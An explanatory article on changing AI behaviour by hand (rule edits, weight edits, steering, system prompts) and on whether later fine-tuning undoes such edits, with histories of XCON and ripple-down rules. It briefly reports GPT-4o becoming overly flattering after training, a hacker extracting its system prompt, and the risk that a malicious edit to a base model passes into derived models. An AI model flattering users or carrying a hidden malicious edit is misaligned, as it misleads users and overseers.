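# Editing learned behaviour by hand, and what later training does to the edits

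## What it means to edit learned behaviour by hand

A hand edit is a change to an AI system's behaviour that a person specifies directly instead of leaving to training on data. In the 1980s, engineers rewrote rules in expert systems. Today they also alter numbers inside language models or add a sentence to the instructions a model receives. Developers keep training most of these systems, so the next update may undo an edit that works now.

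A chatbot's wrong answer about an airline's refund policy is an ordinary example of a fault to correct. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt looked for a flight on Air Canada's website and used the chatbot there. According to the decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot suggested that Moffatt could apply for a reduced bereavement fare retroactively. The chatbot allowed 90 days for this, as Fox Business reported in *Air Canada chatbot gave a customer wrong info*, but the airline's web page ruled out refunds for completed travel. The airline had to pay. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes chatbots that still fill gaps with invented answers that sound like policy.

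### Five places for one correction

Suppose an airline wants to correct this one answer. What a person can change depends on the kind of system, so imagine five versions of the chatbot.

The simplest case is a set of if-then rules that people wrote. One rule is "if the fare is a bereavement fare and the trip is over, offer the refund form". If an engineer replaces "offer the refund form" with "explain that the airline pays no refund after travel", anyone who can read the rule can see what changed.

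Another version learned from past conversations when to offer the form. Such a learned mapping from situations to actions is called a policy. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, gives the example of a thermostat, where the situation is the room's temperature and the action is switching the heater on or off. Trial and error might produce the policy "on below 70°F, otherwise off". A neural network's policy can't be written on one line, but a readable program can sometimes be fitted to it. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) does this with decision trees, which are chains of simple tests. Its algorithm collects situations, records the trained policy's action in each, and fits a tree to the records. It then runs the tree, adds the trained policy's actions for the situations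 that come up, and fits again. After several rounds it keeps the best tree and converts it into a program. With such a program, the airline's engineer can change the line on bereavement fares much as one changes a rule, but nobody wrote that line or knows offhand why the lines around it look as they do.

Most chatbots today are neural networks without any such line. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies them by matrices whose entries, the weights, come from training. In the GPT models that Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, examined, layer *l* adds two terms to a token's vector:

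*h*(*l*) = *h*(*l* − 1) + *a*(*l*) + *m*(*l*)

The term *a* comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and *m* comes from a small network that processes each token separately. GPT-2 XL, a small model by present standards, has 1.5 billion parameters, which are weights and other trained numbers. No single parameter stores the bereavement rule, but an engineer can calculate a small change to one matrix that makes the model give a different answer about bereavement refunds. Making such a change is called model editing.

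The vectors *h* are activations, which the model computes afresh for every input, while its weights stay the same from one conversation to the next. Software can change the activations as the model computes them, for instance by adding a fixed steering vector at one layer. Steering seems better suited to changing a tendency than a single fact. The airline might use it to make the chatbot more hesitant about promising money.

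Last, the airline can leave the model unchanged and work around it. A filter can block any reply that offers a refund after travel. A system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message, can state the correct policy. Lambert mentions that developers use system prompts "to patch behaviors". SERAC, a more elaborate method surveyed by Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023) in *Editing Large Language Models*, stores corrections separately from the unchanged model. A classifier estimates whether a new question falls under a stored correction. If it does, a separate model receives the correction with the question and answers. Otherwise, the original model answers.

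### How training differs

In all five versions, a person specifies the new behaviour, or at least the exact intervention. In training, a person chooses data and a measure of error or reward, and an algorithm calculates which numbers to change. The result can surprise the people who chose the data.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, to improve its default personality. The result surprised the company, and its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* calls it "overly flattering or agreeable". The training had produced this behaviour even though OpenAI's written specification had a whole section against sycophancy, as Steven Adler, a former safety researcher there, pointed out to Fortune (2025). OpenAI first responded with a hand edit outside the weights, a new system prompt. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) compares the two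 versions, which a hacker had extracted, and shows that the old one contained an instruction to adapt to the user over the course of the conversation. OpenAI then withdrew the whole update, which took 24 hours according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy*, and began to revise how it collects feedback and uses it in training.

A language model's training starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on smaller and more specific data. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply prompts together with good answers, and the algorithm raises the probability of those answers token by token. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works on whole answers instead. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. From many such choices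 the developers train a reward model, usually itself a language model, which gives every answer a score *r*. The usual assumption is that

P(people prefer answer 1 to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)),

so that a lead of one point stands for a 73% chance of being the preferred answer. The developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. They can go round again, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, by collecting new comparisons on the updated model's answers and refining the reward model. Lambert reports that leading models now go through many rounds of training.

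No one states the rule on bereavement fares during this procedure. The model may learn it if the comparisons happen to include the question. This is a roundabout way to teach a single fact, but it may be the only workable way to teach tone and judgement, because few people could write a rule that distinguishes warm from flattering. Lambert gives such hard-to-specify preferences as the reason RLHF exists.

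Fine-tuning also varies in how much of the model it may change. Full fine-tuning updates every parameter. LoRA, a cheaper method, leaves the original weight matrix *W*₀ frozen and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product it adds. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, write the result as

*W* = *W*₀ + (*α*/*r*)*BA*

Here *r* is the rank, the narrow dimension that the two thin matrices share (not the reward score above), and *α* sets the strength of the addition. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, full fine-tuning trains about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA trains 65,536. According to *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), the method is based on the hypothesis that the changes needed in fine-tuning have a low rank anyway.

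Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher, or fits a simpler program to those outputs, as with the decision trees above. Developers use it to pass skills from a strong model to a smaller one and, more recently, to merge several specialised models into one. The student learns from the teacher's outputs and does not copy its weights, so a hand edit to the teacher reaches the student reliably only if the distillation prompts elicit the edited behaviour.

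### Why later training can undo an edit

Further training changes the same parameters to reduce the loss on new data. Unless someone includes the edited case in that data, forgetting the edit does not increase the loss.

In a toy example, a single score decides the chatbot's answer. If the score is above zero, the chatbot tells customers to apply before travel, and if it is below zero, it tells them to apply afterwards. The score is *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂, where the *w* are weights and the *a* activations. Bereavement questions produce the activations (1, 1). Questions about lost baggage, where "afterwards" is correct, produce (1, 0). With *w*₁ = −0.4 and *w*₂ = 0.1, the scores are −0.3 and −0.4, so both kinds of question get the answer "afterwards". An engineer raises *w*₂ to 0.6. Bereavement questions now score +0.2 and get the correct answer, "before travel", while baggage questions stay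 at −0.4. Later the airline fine-tunes the chatbot on baggage questions to make those answers firmer, and the training lowers *w*₁ to −0.7. Bereavement questions now score −0.1 and get the wrong answer again, even though the training data contained no bereavement questions and the edited weight did not change.

LoRA leaves the edited numbers in *W*₀ unchanged, but it adds the contribution of *BA* to the layer's output, which can cancel the edit's effect. The drift penalty in RLHF gives some protection, but developers compute it on answers to the training prompts, so it does little to protect facts unrelated to those prompts.

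Fine-tuning cannot overwrite edits made outside the weights, such as a filter or a system prompt, but it changes the model they apply to. A filter written to catch one phrasing may miss the fine-tuned model's phrasing, and a steering vector derived from the old activations may have a different effect on the new ones.

### What an overseer gains

Despite these risks, hand edits are attractive mostly because they are fast. OpenAI could replace a paragraph of instructions overnight, while a change in how it gathers feedback has to wait for another round of training. Hand edits are also meant to be precise. The airline wants to change one answer and leave everything else alone, and a new training run doesn't limit the change in that way. An edit can also leave a record that other people can read, check and reverse. A rule or a prompt already serves as that record, but for a weight edit somebody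 has to write down the intended change, because a reviewer can't work it out from a list of altered matrix entries.

Edits can cause problems whether or not they survive later training. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) observe in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* that if fine-tuning damages edits, operators must repeat them after every adaptation, and that if edits persist, a malicious edit to a base model can pass unnoticed into every model built from it.

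### Measuring an edit

We can ask of any hand edit, wherever it is made, whether it did what was wanted, what else it changed, and whether it survived when developers trained the system again or replaced it. Yao and colleagues make the first two questions precise by defining an edit's scope as the edited input and its close equivalents. The edited model should give the new answer inside that scope and answer as it did before outside it.

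In this invented example, an airline edits its chatbot's weights to change 200 answers about fares, and later fine-tunes the model on baggage questions.

| Measure | What the tester counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Edit success | Edited questions that now get the intended answer | 190 of 200 (95%) |
| Success on paraphrases | Rewordings of those questions that get it too | 320 of 400 (80%) |
| Effect on neighbouring cases | Questions about other fares with an unchanged answer | 460 of 500 (92%) |
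| General ability | Score on a broad test before and after the edits | 70.0 before, 68.5 after |
| Retention | Successful edits that still work after fine-tuning | 152 of 190 (80%) |

Researchers usually call the first three reliability (or efficacy), generalization (or generality) and locality (or specificity). Papers as recent as *ROSE* (2026) still use them, but papers can use the same name for different tests. Yao and colleagues count an edit as successful if the new answer is the model's most probable one. Meng and colleagues, on their CounterFact dataset, require only that the new answer be more probable than the old one. If the chatbot gives the new answer, "before travel", a probability of 30%, the old answer, "afterwards", 20%, and "ask an agent" 50%, the edit passes the looser test and fails the stricter one.

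Testing with paraphrases shows whether an edit works beyond its exact wording. Portability tests are harder and check whether the model can answer a question about a consequence of the edited fact. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) includes the question "In which country was the music genre played by Hamid Drake created?", which takes two steps to answer, whereas a locality question about the same musician asks only what type of music he plays.

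The choice of neighbours matters. Meng and colleagues warn that a random unrelated fact is a poor test for damage, because an edit is most likely to spill over onto similar subjects. When they edited a model to place the physicist Pierre Curie in medicine, some methods also made it place Robert Millikan, another physicist, in medicine. For the airline, questions about student fares are a better check than questions about French history. Strict locality also penalises any change to a neighbouring answer, so an edit that happens to correct a wrong answer about student fares loses a point.

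Many small edits may add up to damage too widespread for tests on neighbouring inputs to catch, so studies also test the model's general ability. *SCAN* (2026) does this with broad datasets such as MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) compares results on four tasks, including open-domain question answering, before and after editing.

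Retention needs the most careful reading. Of the airline's 190 successful edits, 152 still work after fine-tuning and 38 do not. Cheng and colleagues call the first group stable and the second erased, and they call the erased share, here 20%, the edit flip ratio. Suppose also that 4 of the 10 edits that had failed now happen to work. Overall edit success is then 156 of 200, or 78%. The same loss can be reported as a drop of 17 percentage points (from 95% to 78%), a relative fall of 18%, or a flip ratio of 20%, but only the flip ratio tracks each edit individually.

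A retention figure also needs a baseline. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) therefore tracks facts the model had already learned alongside the edited ones. If the airline's chatbot keeps 99% of its ordinary knowledge but only 80% of its edits, the edits are fragile. If it loses a fifth of both, the problem is the fine-tuning. When an edit changes how often a model does something, retention is the share of that change that remains. For example, if steering makes the chatbot decline to promise money 80% of the time instead of 20%, and fine-tuning lowers the rate to 50%, half of the edit's effect remains.

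## XCON, a rule base that had to be rewritten every year

Rule-based expert systems of the 1980s, such as XCON, had no later training that could undo an edit. People wrote the rules, and each rule stayed as written until a person changed it. XCON therefore shows how much work it takes to edit readable behaviour when no training interferes. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University began building the system, then called R1, in December 1978 for the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), which later renamed it XCON.

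DEC let customers choose the parts of a computer from a long list, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. Somebody had to check each order for missing parts and work out where everything should go. A typical order for the VAX-11/780, the first computer R1 handled, had about 90 components, including cabinets, disk drives and cables. R1 took the order and produced diagrams for the technicians who assembled the machine. DEC's manufacturing organisation began using it regularly in January 1980.

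### From an order to a configuration

*R1* (McDermott, 1980) describes the program when it had 772 rules. Each rule, also called a production, has conditions and actions. The rules stay the same from order to order, but a separate working memory starts empty for each order and fills with facts about it, such as its components, which of them already have a place, and the current subtask. A database lists about eight properties, such as voltage, for each of the 420 components available for the VAX.

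An interpreter finds all the rules whose conditions match facts in working memory, picks one and fires it, which means carrying out its actions. These usually add, change or delete facts. The interpreter then matches the rules against the changed memory and repeats the cycle until no rule matches or an action stops the run. In a test on 50 orders, according to McDermott's conference version of *R1*, an order took 1,056 rule firings on average and two and a half minutes of processor time.

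When several rules match, the interpreter fires a more specific rule over a more general one. A rule is more specific than another if it matches all the same facts and at least one more. R1 also divides the job into subtasks, and a rule can fire only while its subtask is active. Each subtask has a closing rule whose only condition is that the subtask is active. This is the most general rule in the subtask, so it fires only when no other rule there can.

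One of the nine rules for assigning power supplies amounts to this in plain English:

> **If** the current subtask is assigning power supplies, a unibus adaptor is at a known position in a cabinet, there is room for a power supply for that position, and a power supply and an H7101 regulator are available,
> **then** put the power supply and the regulator in that space.

A unibus adaptor connects the computer's main bus to peripheral devices. Suppose the adaptor is the only module still without power and the customer ordered neither a power supply nor a regulator. The rule above, number 7 in its subtask, can't fire yet.

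1. Rule 1 matches because no power supply is available. It adds one of the right voltage and frequency to the order.
2. Rule 2, which covers modules of any type, now matches and would install the power supply without a regulator. Rule 6 also matches, because it applies to unibus adaptors for which no regulator is available. As the more specialised rule, it fires first and adds an H7101 to the order.
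3. Rule 2 still matches, but so does rule 7, which matches one more fact, the regulator. Rule 7 fires and installs both parts.
4. The space is now full, no other rule in the subtask matches, and the closing rule ends it.

### Writing and correcting the rules

McDermott wrote the first version after five or six days of tutoring and a lot of time reading two manuals. It had about 250 rules and could configure simple orders. Much of the remaining knowledge existed only in the heads of DEC's experts, who found it hard to state in the abstract but easy to apply to a faulty diagram. So McDermott showed them R1's output. When they found a mistake, he looked for the rule responsible, asked what was wrong with its conditions, and modified it or split it in two, so that R1 no longer treated two different situations alike.

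In late 1979 six experts checked R1's configurations for 50 orders and found 12 mistakes. McDermott and a DEC engineer fixed the rules and component descriptions and reran the faulty orders, which R1 then configured correctly. The reruns are good evidence of edit success but little evidence about side effects, because a correction could have spoiled an order that R1 had previously configured correctly, and rerunning the faulty orders wouldn't reveal that.

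Regular use revealed many more problems. McDermott reports in *The Formative Years* that from May to December 1980, the people supervising R1 in the factories sent in problem reports on about 40% of orders. The reports fell fairly evenly into five classes: wrong component descriptions, incorrect rules, missing rules, faulty input, and complaints about configurations that were in fact correct. Incorrect or missing rules therefore accounted for about two-fifths of the reports, or roughly one order in six.

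### New products and old mistakes

The rule base grew for most of its life. The figures below up to 1980 come from McDermott's history, and the last one comes from *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987). The 1982 and 1983 figures originally come from *R1 Revisited* (AI Magazine, Vol. 5 No. 3, 1984), in which Judith Bachant of DEC and McDermott describe the first four years of use. KubeDojo's *The Rule-Based Fortune* retells that account.

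| Date | Rules (approximate) | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Demonstration |
| September 1979 | 750 | After the experts' first corrections |
| June 1980 | 500 | After a complete rewrite |
| December 1980 | 850 | In use at all DEC's US assembly plants |
| 1982 | 2,000 | More computer models |
| November 1983 | 3,300 | All DEC systems sold in significant volume |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Successor under development |

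According to McDermott, R1 gained about 350 rules in the second half of 1980. Of these, 250 were extensions that gave it new abilities, and 100 were repairs that supplied knowledge problem reports had shown to be missing. The largest extensions, at about 100 rules each, dealt with floor plans for the customer's room and special requests from customers who ordered many similar machines.

About 50 more rules changed behaviour that was already working as intended. About a fifth of orders were incomplete, and R1 added the missing parts, which was one of the main reasons for building it. But the factory wanted to assemble what the customer had ordered while it asked about the missing parts, so R1's diagrams for these orders were useless for assembly. The new rules made R1 configure such orders a second time, leaving out any part that needed something the customer hadn't ordered.

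According to KubeDojo's retelling of Bachant and McDermott's account, missing and incorrect rules could become rare with time, but new products kept coming and missing component descriptions kept turning up. By November 1983, R1 had 5,500 of these descriptions. Even after tens of thousands of orders, it had processed only some of the configurations that customers could request.

By 1987, according to Soloway and colleagues, about half of XCON's 6,200 rules changed every year, or about 12 per working day. Wright (1993) cites a DEC estimate that 40 to 50% of the product knowledge changed each year. The two figures may not be independent, since Wright takes the estimate from Bachant, who also co-wrote the 1987 assessment. Neither figure separates repairs from changes made for new products, though the earlier history suggests that products accounted for much of the change. Once DEC stopped selling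 a disk drive, the rules about it were of no use, even if they had been retained perfectly.

DEC planned a group of 12 for the first year of this work: a manager, five people to maintain and extend the program, three to collect component data and three to work on how other departments used R1. The programmers needed about three months to become proficient in OPS5, the rule language of the rewritten system. Polit, a DEC engineer, recalls in *R1 And Beyond* (1984) that the group took about a year to take over maintenance, even with much help from Carnegie Mellon. DEC then set up a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship for the people who would support its expert systems. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of such a system.

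### How a local change acts at a distance

In the 1980 report, McDermott called refining and extending a system like R1 "quite easy", and that year's extensions did go in with almost no change to existing rules. But adding a rule is easy partly because its author can leave the others alone, and changing existing rules is harder. Rewriting R1 in 1980 took four people about four person-months in total. They removed about 150 rules, a third of the total, by cutting redundancy, finding generalisations and simplifying how R1 did the task, although the new version could do more. McDermott concluded that adding knowledge bit by bit tends to make a rule base "convoluted", and expected that R1 would need more than one such rewrite.

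Part of the difficulty is that the firing order of the rules is implicit. Rule 7 fires before rule 2 only because it matches the same facts and one more. Suppose an engineer adds a condition to rule 2 that the voltage must be known, and rule 7 has no such condition. Each rule now matches a fact that the other doesn't, so the preference for special cases no longer decides between them. If rule 2 happens to fire first, the unibus adaptor gets a power supply without its regulator. The fault appears in a case that rule 7 was meant to handle, although the engineer never edited rule 7. Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991) argue in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability* that replacing such implicit choices with explicit control strategies makes rules more predictable.

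Editing one rule can also affect later rules through working memory. A rule leaves facts there that any later rule may use, without either rule calling the other by name. Dividing the job into subtasks limits when a rule can fire, but the facts it leaves remain after the subtask ends. For example, R1 assigns boxes to cabinets before it fills the boxes with modules. The position of the boxes affects the length of the bus, and if the bus is too long, R1 has to add a repeater. Editing a rule about boxes can therefore change whether a later rule adds a repeater. R1 also configures most of an order in a single pass, without revising earlier decisions, so later rules build on a wrong fact instead of exposing it.

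Some rules compensate for other rules. A maintainer who finds a wrong fact can repair the rule that produced it or add a rule that corrects the fact afterwards. The added rule depends on what the existing rules do, although adding it looks safer because it leaves them unchanged. If a later change improves one of the existing rules, the added rule may stop matching or may correct something that is already right. R1's extension for special requests, which McDermott and Steele describe, had a good reason to use this technique. When a customer's command applied, the added rules overrode the normal decision and then let the normal rules continue. Yen and colleagues say a major difficulty is that the function of a rule is usually not well specified. A maintainer may therefore be unable to tell a basic rule from an old repair.

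### A correct patch that breaks another order

An invented example with three rules combines these effects. A small configuration program starts with two:

- **Rule A:** If a cabinet has no power supply, add a standard one.
- **Rule B:** If a cabinet has a standard power supply, two disk drives and a tape drive, replace the power supply with a large one and add a fan.

Somebody wrote rule B after an expert rejected the diagram for one such cabinet. The expert described the right result for that order, and nobody asked whether two disk drives are too much for a standard power supply even without the tape drive. They are. When a report arrives about a cabinet with only two disk drives, an engineer adds a third rule:

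- **Rule C:** If a cabinet has no power supply and has two disk drives, add a large power supply.

Rule C is correct, since every cabinet with two disk drives needs a large power supply. It is also a special case of rule A, so it fires first, and rule A then no longer matches.

| Cabinet contains | Before the patch | After the patch |
|---|---|---|
| One disk drive | Standard supply (right) | Standard supply (right) |
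| Two disk drives | Standard supply (wrong) | Large supply (right) |
| Two disk drives and a tape drive | Large supply and fan (right) | Large supply, no fan (wrong) |

In the last cabinet, rule B used to fire only after rule A made its mistake, and then corrected it. With rule C in place, the mistake never happens, so rule B never fires and nothing adds the fan. The engineer would have to rewrite rule B so that it adds a fan regardless of the power supply.

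A reviewer who reads only rule C will find nothing wrong with it, and the order in the report now comes out right. Regression tests, which are stored cases rerun after every change, would catch the fault only if one of them included a cabinet with both kinds of drive. Ripple-down rules, another way of building expert systems, limit this kind of damage by attaching each correction to the rule whose answer it corrects.

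### RIME and its assessment

In 1987 XCON still performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder to change, according to Soloway and colleagues. Yen and colleagues call its maintenance a "nightmare". DEC responded by developing a new rule language, RIME, and began writing XCON's successor in it.

RIME stood for "R1's Implicit Made Explicit". In OPS5, a maintainer had to work out a rule's purpose from its conditions and actions. RIME had developers assign each rule to a defined part of the task and to a step in a fixed procedure, such as proposing possible operations, eliminating unsuitable ones, selecting one or carrying it out. In the invented example, an engineer changing how the program selects a power supply would then have a reason to look at the other rules for selecting one. The engineer would be more likely to find rule B, but RIME could not guarantee that they would notice how it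 depended on rule A.

DEC was still writing the new system, so Soloway and colleagues could assess only its "potential" for easier maintenance. They could compare how the two systems organised their rules and judge whether a maintainer could more easily see what a rule was for. They could not show that maintenance had become cheaper over the years or that fewer patches broke other orders.

Any advantage of XCON-in-RIME over XCON could also come partly from starting afresh after seven years of additions. The 1980 rewrite had made R1 much smaller and clearer, although OPS5 differed from the older language only in how it expressed conditions, and a simple translation would have taken a few weeks. To separate the effect of RIME from that of rewriting, DEC would have had to rewrite XCON in OPS5 as well and have maintainers make the same changes to both new versions.

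## Ripple-down rules, corrections made by pathologists in daily use

While DEC was reorganising XCON's 6,200 rules, researchers in Sydney were struggling to maintain GARVAN-ES1, which had grown to some 650 rules for 60 diagnoses. The system added comments to thyroid test reports to help family doctors interpret the results. It went into service in 1984, and Richards (2009), in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*, counts it among the first four medical expert systems in routine use. Gaines and Compton, in *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases*, put the pace of development at about two rules a day.

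Compton and Jansen traced the problem to how experts explain their decisions. When asked about a decision, experts justify it rather than report how they reached it, and the justification varies with the context. A pathologist may cite one test result to explain why a patient isn't healthy, and another to explain why the patient has a particular disorder rather than a similar one. Both explanations are accurate in context, but problems arise when someone turns either into a rule for every patient.

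Compton and Jansen's ripple-down rules keep each justification in the context where the expert gave it. The version of GARVAN-ES1 rebuilt in this way had about 550 simpler rules, and developers could add around ten an hour. As with XCON's rewrites, some of the gain may have come from rebuilding a system whose answers people already knew.

### How an expert adds a correction

Every rule has conditions, a conclusion and up to two branches. Cases that meet the conditions take the exception branch, and the rest take the else branch. The top rule has no conditions, so every case meets it, and its conclusion in the thyroid system is "no thyroid disorder". A case moves down the tree until the branch it would take next is empty. Its diagnosis is the conclusion of the last rule whose conditions it met.

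If a pathologist disagrees with that diagnosis, the software attaches a new rule to the empty branch, so only cases that take the same path reach it. The software also stores the case that prompted the rule as the rule's cornerstone case. To write the conditions, the pathologist compares the new case with the cornerstone case of the rule that gave the wrong diagnosis and picks at least one feature that separates them. If no existing feature separates them, the pathologist has to introduce a new one or accept that the data are not enough to decide the diagnosis.

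In the pure form of the method, nobody edits or deletes an old rule. If the expert tightened a faulty rule, some of its cases could fall back to the diagnosis of the rule above it, so the expert would have to review the cases under both rules.

### Two corrections to the thyroid rules

Gaines and Compton illustrate the procedure with four cases from the thyroid data. T3 and FTI measure thyroid hormones, and TSH is the hormone that stimulates the thyroid. The software has already converted the laboratory results into words such as "low", and numbers stand for the diagnoses.

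| Feature | Case 2 | Case 25 | Case 41 | Case 79 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T3 and FTI | low | low | low | low |
| TSH | normal | high | high | missing |
| Borderline TSH | missing | missing | high | missing |
| Sick | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Hypothyroid | no | no | no | yes |
| Ovulatory | no | yes | no | yes |
| Correct diagnosis | 32 | 11 | 15 | 14 |

The tree already has a rule, written for case 2, that gives diagnosis 32 if T3 and FTI are low. An exception to that rule, written for case 25, gives diagnosis 11 if TSH is also high.

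Case 41 meets the conditions of both rules and gets diagnosis 11, but the correct diagnosis is 15. The pathologist compares it with case 25 and finds three relevant differences: the new patient is sick, is not ovulatory and has a high borderline TSH reading. The pathologist picks "sick" as the condition for a new rule, which becomes an exception to the rule for case 25.

Case 79 has no TSH result, so it fails the test for high TSH and gets diagnosis 32 instead of 14. This time the comparison is with case 2. The pathologist picks the missing TSH result and the hypothyroid entry, and adds "sick", which doesn't separate the two cases but makes the rule narrower. The new rule goes on the else branch of the rule for case 25. This part of the tree now looks like this:

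- If T3 and FTI are low, diagnosis 32 (case 2)
  - except if TSH is high, diagnosis 11 (case 25)
    - except if the patient is sick, diagnosis 15 (case 41)
  - or else, if TSH is missing and the patient is hypothyroid and sick, diagnosis 14 (case 79)

Being sick distinguishes the patient in case 41 from the one in case 25, but the patients in cases 2 and 79 are sick too. An ordinary rule that gave every sick patient diagnosis 15 would therefore match them as well. In the tree, only patients with low T3, low FTI and high TSH reach that rule.

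### What a correction can change

A new rule can change only diagnoses that would otherwise come from one particular existing rule. The correction for case 41 affects only some of the patients who used to get diagnosis 11 from the rule for case 25. XCON's rules had no such limit, because they left behind facts that other rules could use. Ripple-down rules for diagnosis leave no such facts, because each case passes through the tree only once.

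Among the patients within the boundary, only case 25 is certain to keep its diagnosis. Suppose an earlier patient had the same results as case 25 but was sick, and the pathologist accepted diagnosis 11. That case prompted no rule, so the software didn't store it. If the same results come in again, the software will now give diagnosis 15, whether or not that is right.

The pathologist could have avoided this by requiring all three differences. But then a patient who lacked the borderline TSH reading and otherwise matched case 41 would still get diagnosis 11, and the pathologist might soon have to write another rule. A more general rule corrects more cases but is more likely to have side effects. The expert who rebuilt the thyroid rules leaned towards general ones, with an average of 1.3 conditions per rule, compared with 2.5 for a learning algorithm run on the same data.

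Compton, Preston and colleagues, in *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits*, acknowledge that checking against cornerstone cases is "not total validation", and they add a warning for unfamiliar cases. For each path through the tree, the software records the values seen for every feature, and it flags a new case for checking if any value falls outside that record. For example, if a man's results led to the conclusion "pregnant", the software would flag the case because no earlier case on that path was male. When the researchers rebuilt 600 rules of a medical system by hand, the warnings caught every error, and an expert would have had to check about 40% of cases instead of all of them. In larger simulations the warnings missed some errors. The software checks one feature at a time, so a new combination of familiar values can go unflagged.

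Some changes also come from outside the tree. A rule may test whether TSH is high, but a separate program decides what counts as high. Menzies (1999), in *Knowledge maintenance*, points out that ripple-down rules do not maintain such definitions. If a laboratory lowered its cutoff for high TSH, diagnoses could change throughout the tree without anybody adding a rule.

### Repeated rules and reports with several comments

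Because each correction is kept on one path, cases on other paths can't use it, and an expert may have to enter the same rule twice. Compton, Ramadan and colleagues, in *A trade-off between domain knowledge and problem-solving method*, cite simulations in which this happened less often than one might expect.

Reports that need several comments are a bigger problem, because the tree gives each case a single conclusion. If a laboratory has ten possible comments on the thyroid and ten on the kidneys, and any thyroid comment can occur with any kidney comment, the tree needs 100 combined comments instead of 20 separate ones.

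Multiple-classification ripple-down rules, a version from the mid-1990s, have no else branches. The software tests all the top-level rules, then all the exceptions to the rules that matched, and so on. Each path supplies its own conclusion. An expert can refine a wrong comment with an exception, add a missing comment as a separate rule, or remove a comment with a stopping rule, which has an empty conclusion.

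A new rule near the top may now match stored cases from all over the tree, and it has to exclude every one for which its comment would be wrong. Kang, Preston and Compton, in *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules*, describe how the software spares the expert most of this work. It shows the expert one of these cases, and the expert picks a feature that separates it from the new case. The software then discards every stored case that this feature rules out and shows one of the rest, repeating the process until none remain. According to Compton, Ramadan and colleagues, experts had to look at only two or three cases, even when as many as 600 could reach a rule.

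The new version therefore checks a correction against more stored cases than the original did. To test it, Kang and colleagues replaced the human expert with a program and compared the resulting rule bases with rules learned directly from data. The error rate on the thyroid data started at 22.7%, the rate for a system that never comments. As the simulated experts added corrections, errors fell to about the level of the learned rules, which were slightly better once many cases were available. However, the simulated experts were rule bases learned from the whole dataset, including the quarter set aside for testing. This may have made the corrections look better than they were.

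### PEIRS and its commercial successors

PEIRS, the Pathology Expert Interpretative Reporting System, was the first ripple-down system in routine use. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, an appendix to a book on the method, dates its use at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney to 1991–1995. The developers wrote about 200 rules before the launch. A chemical pathology registrar, a doctor training in the specialty, then added rules while the laboratory was using the system, until there were about 2,000. The laboratory issued about 500 reports a day. PEIRS supplied comments for about 100 of them, and a pathologist checked those comments.

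Compton, Ramadan and colleagues put the time per rule at about three minutes, so 2,000 rules would take about 100 hours. XCON needed a team, but configuring a computer is a harder task because the parts of a configuration depend on one another, while a diagnosis can usually stand alone.

Members of the PEIRS group later founded Pacific Knowledge Systems, which sells a multiple-classification version to laboratories. In *Experience with Ripple-Down Rules* (2006), Compton, Peters and colleagues report that pathologists at one laboratory added over 16,000 rules in 29 months, while the software interpreted 6 million cases. That is about 550 rules a month, or one for every 375 cases.

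The appendix also describes a rule base that grew to 3,000 rules over eight years. Experts spent about 28 hours adding rules in the first year and about 10 hours or less in each later year. The median time per rule across the company's customers was a minute or two. *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (2011), which uses the company's logs, finds that experts kept adding rules for years and that neither the size nor the age of the rule base slowed them down. These times cover only entering a rule, not the time a pathologist has already spent reading the report and noticing what is wrong with the comment.

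There is less evidence on whether the comments were right. Beamtree (2023), as the company is now called, cites a study of 7.5 million reports from 12 laboratories in 2011, in which 85.4% went out without a manual check. Pathologists decide which reports need checking, so the figure measures how much they trusted the system and is only weak evidence of its accuracy. The researchers also have an interest in the product's success. Compton, who took part in much of this research, owns a small shareholding in the company.

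### Learning the tree again from data

A laboratory with thousands of diagnosed cases can also build a new tree automatically, using Gaines and Compton's algorithm, Induct. Induct picks the most common diagnosis other than the default and builds a rule for it, one condition at a time. It then searches for exceptions among the cases the rule covers, and for further rules among the rest.

To choose conditions, Induct calculates how easily chance could have produced a rule as good as the one it is considering. Suppose a share *p* of all cases has the diagnosis, and the rule selects *s* cases, of which *c* have it. The probability that *s* cases picked at random would include at least *c* correct ones is

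*r* = Σ (*s* choose *i*) · *p*^*i* · (1 − *p*)^(*s* − *i*), summed from *i* = *c* to *i* = *s*

If 20% of cases have the diagnosis, a rule that selects five cases, four of them correctly, has an *r* of about 0.007, and a rule that selects a single case correctly has an *r* of 0.2. With a threshold of 1%, Induct would keep the first rule and reject the second. A pathologist will write a rule after seeing one case, because he or she knows what makes that case different.

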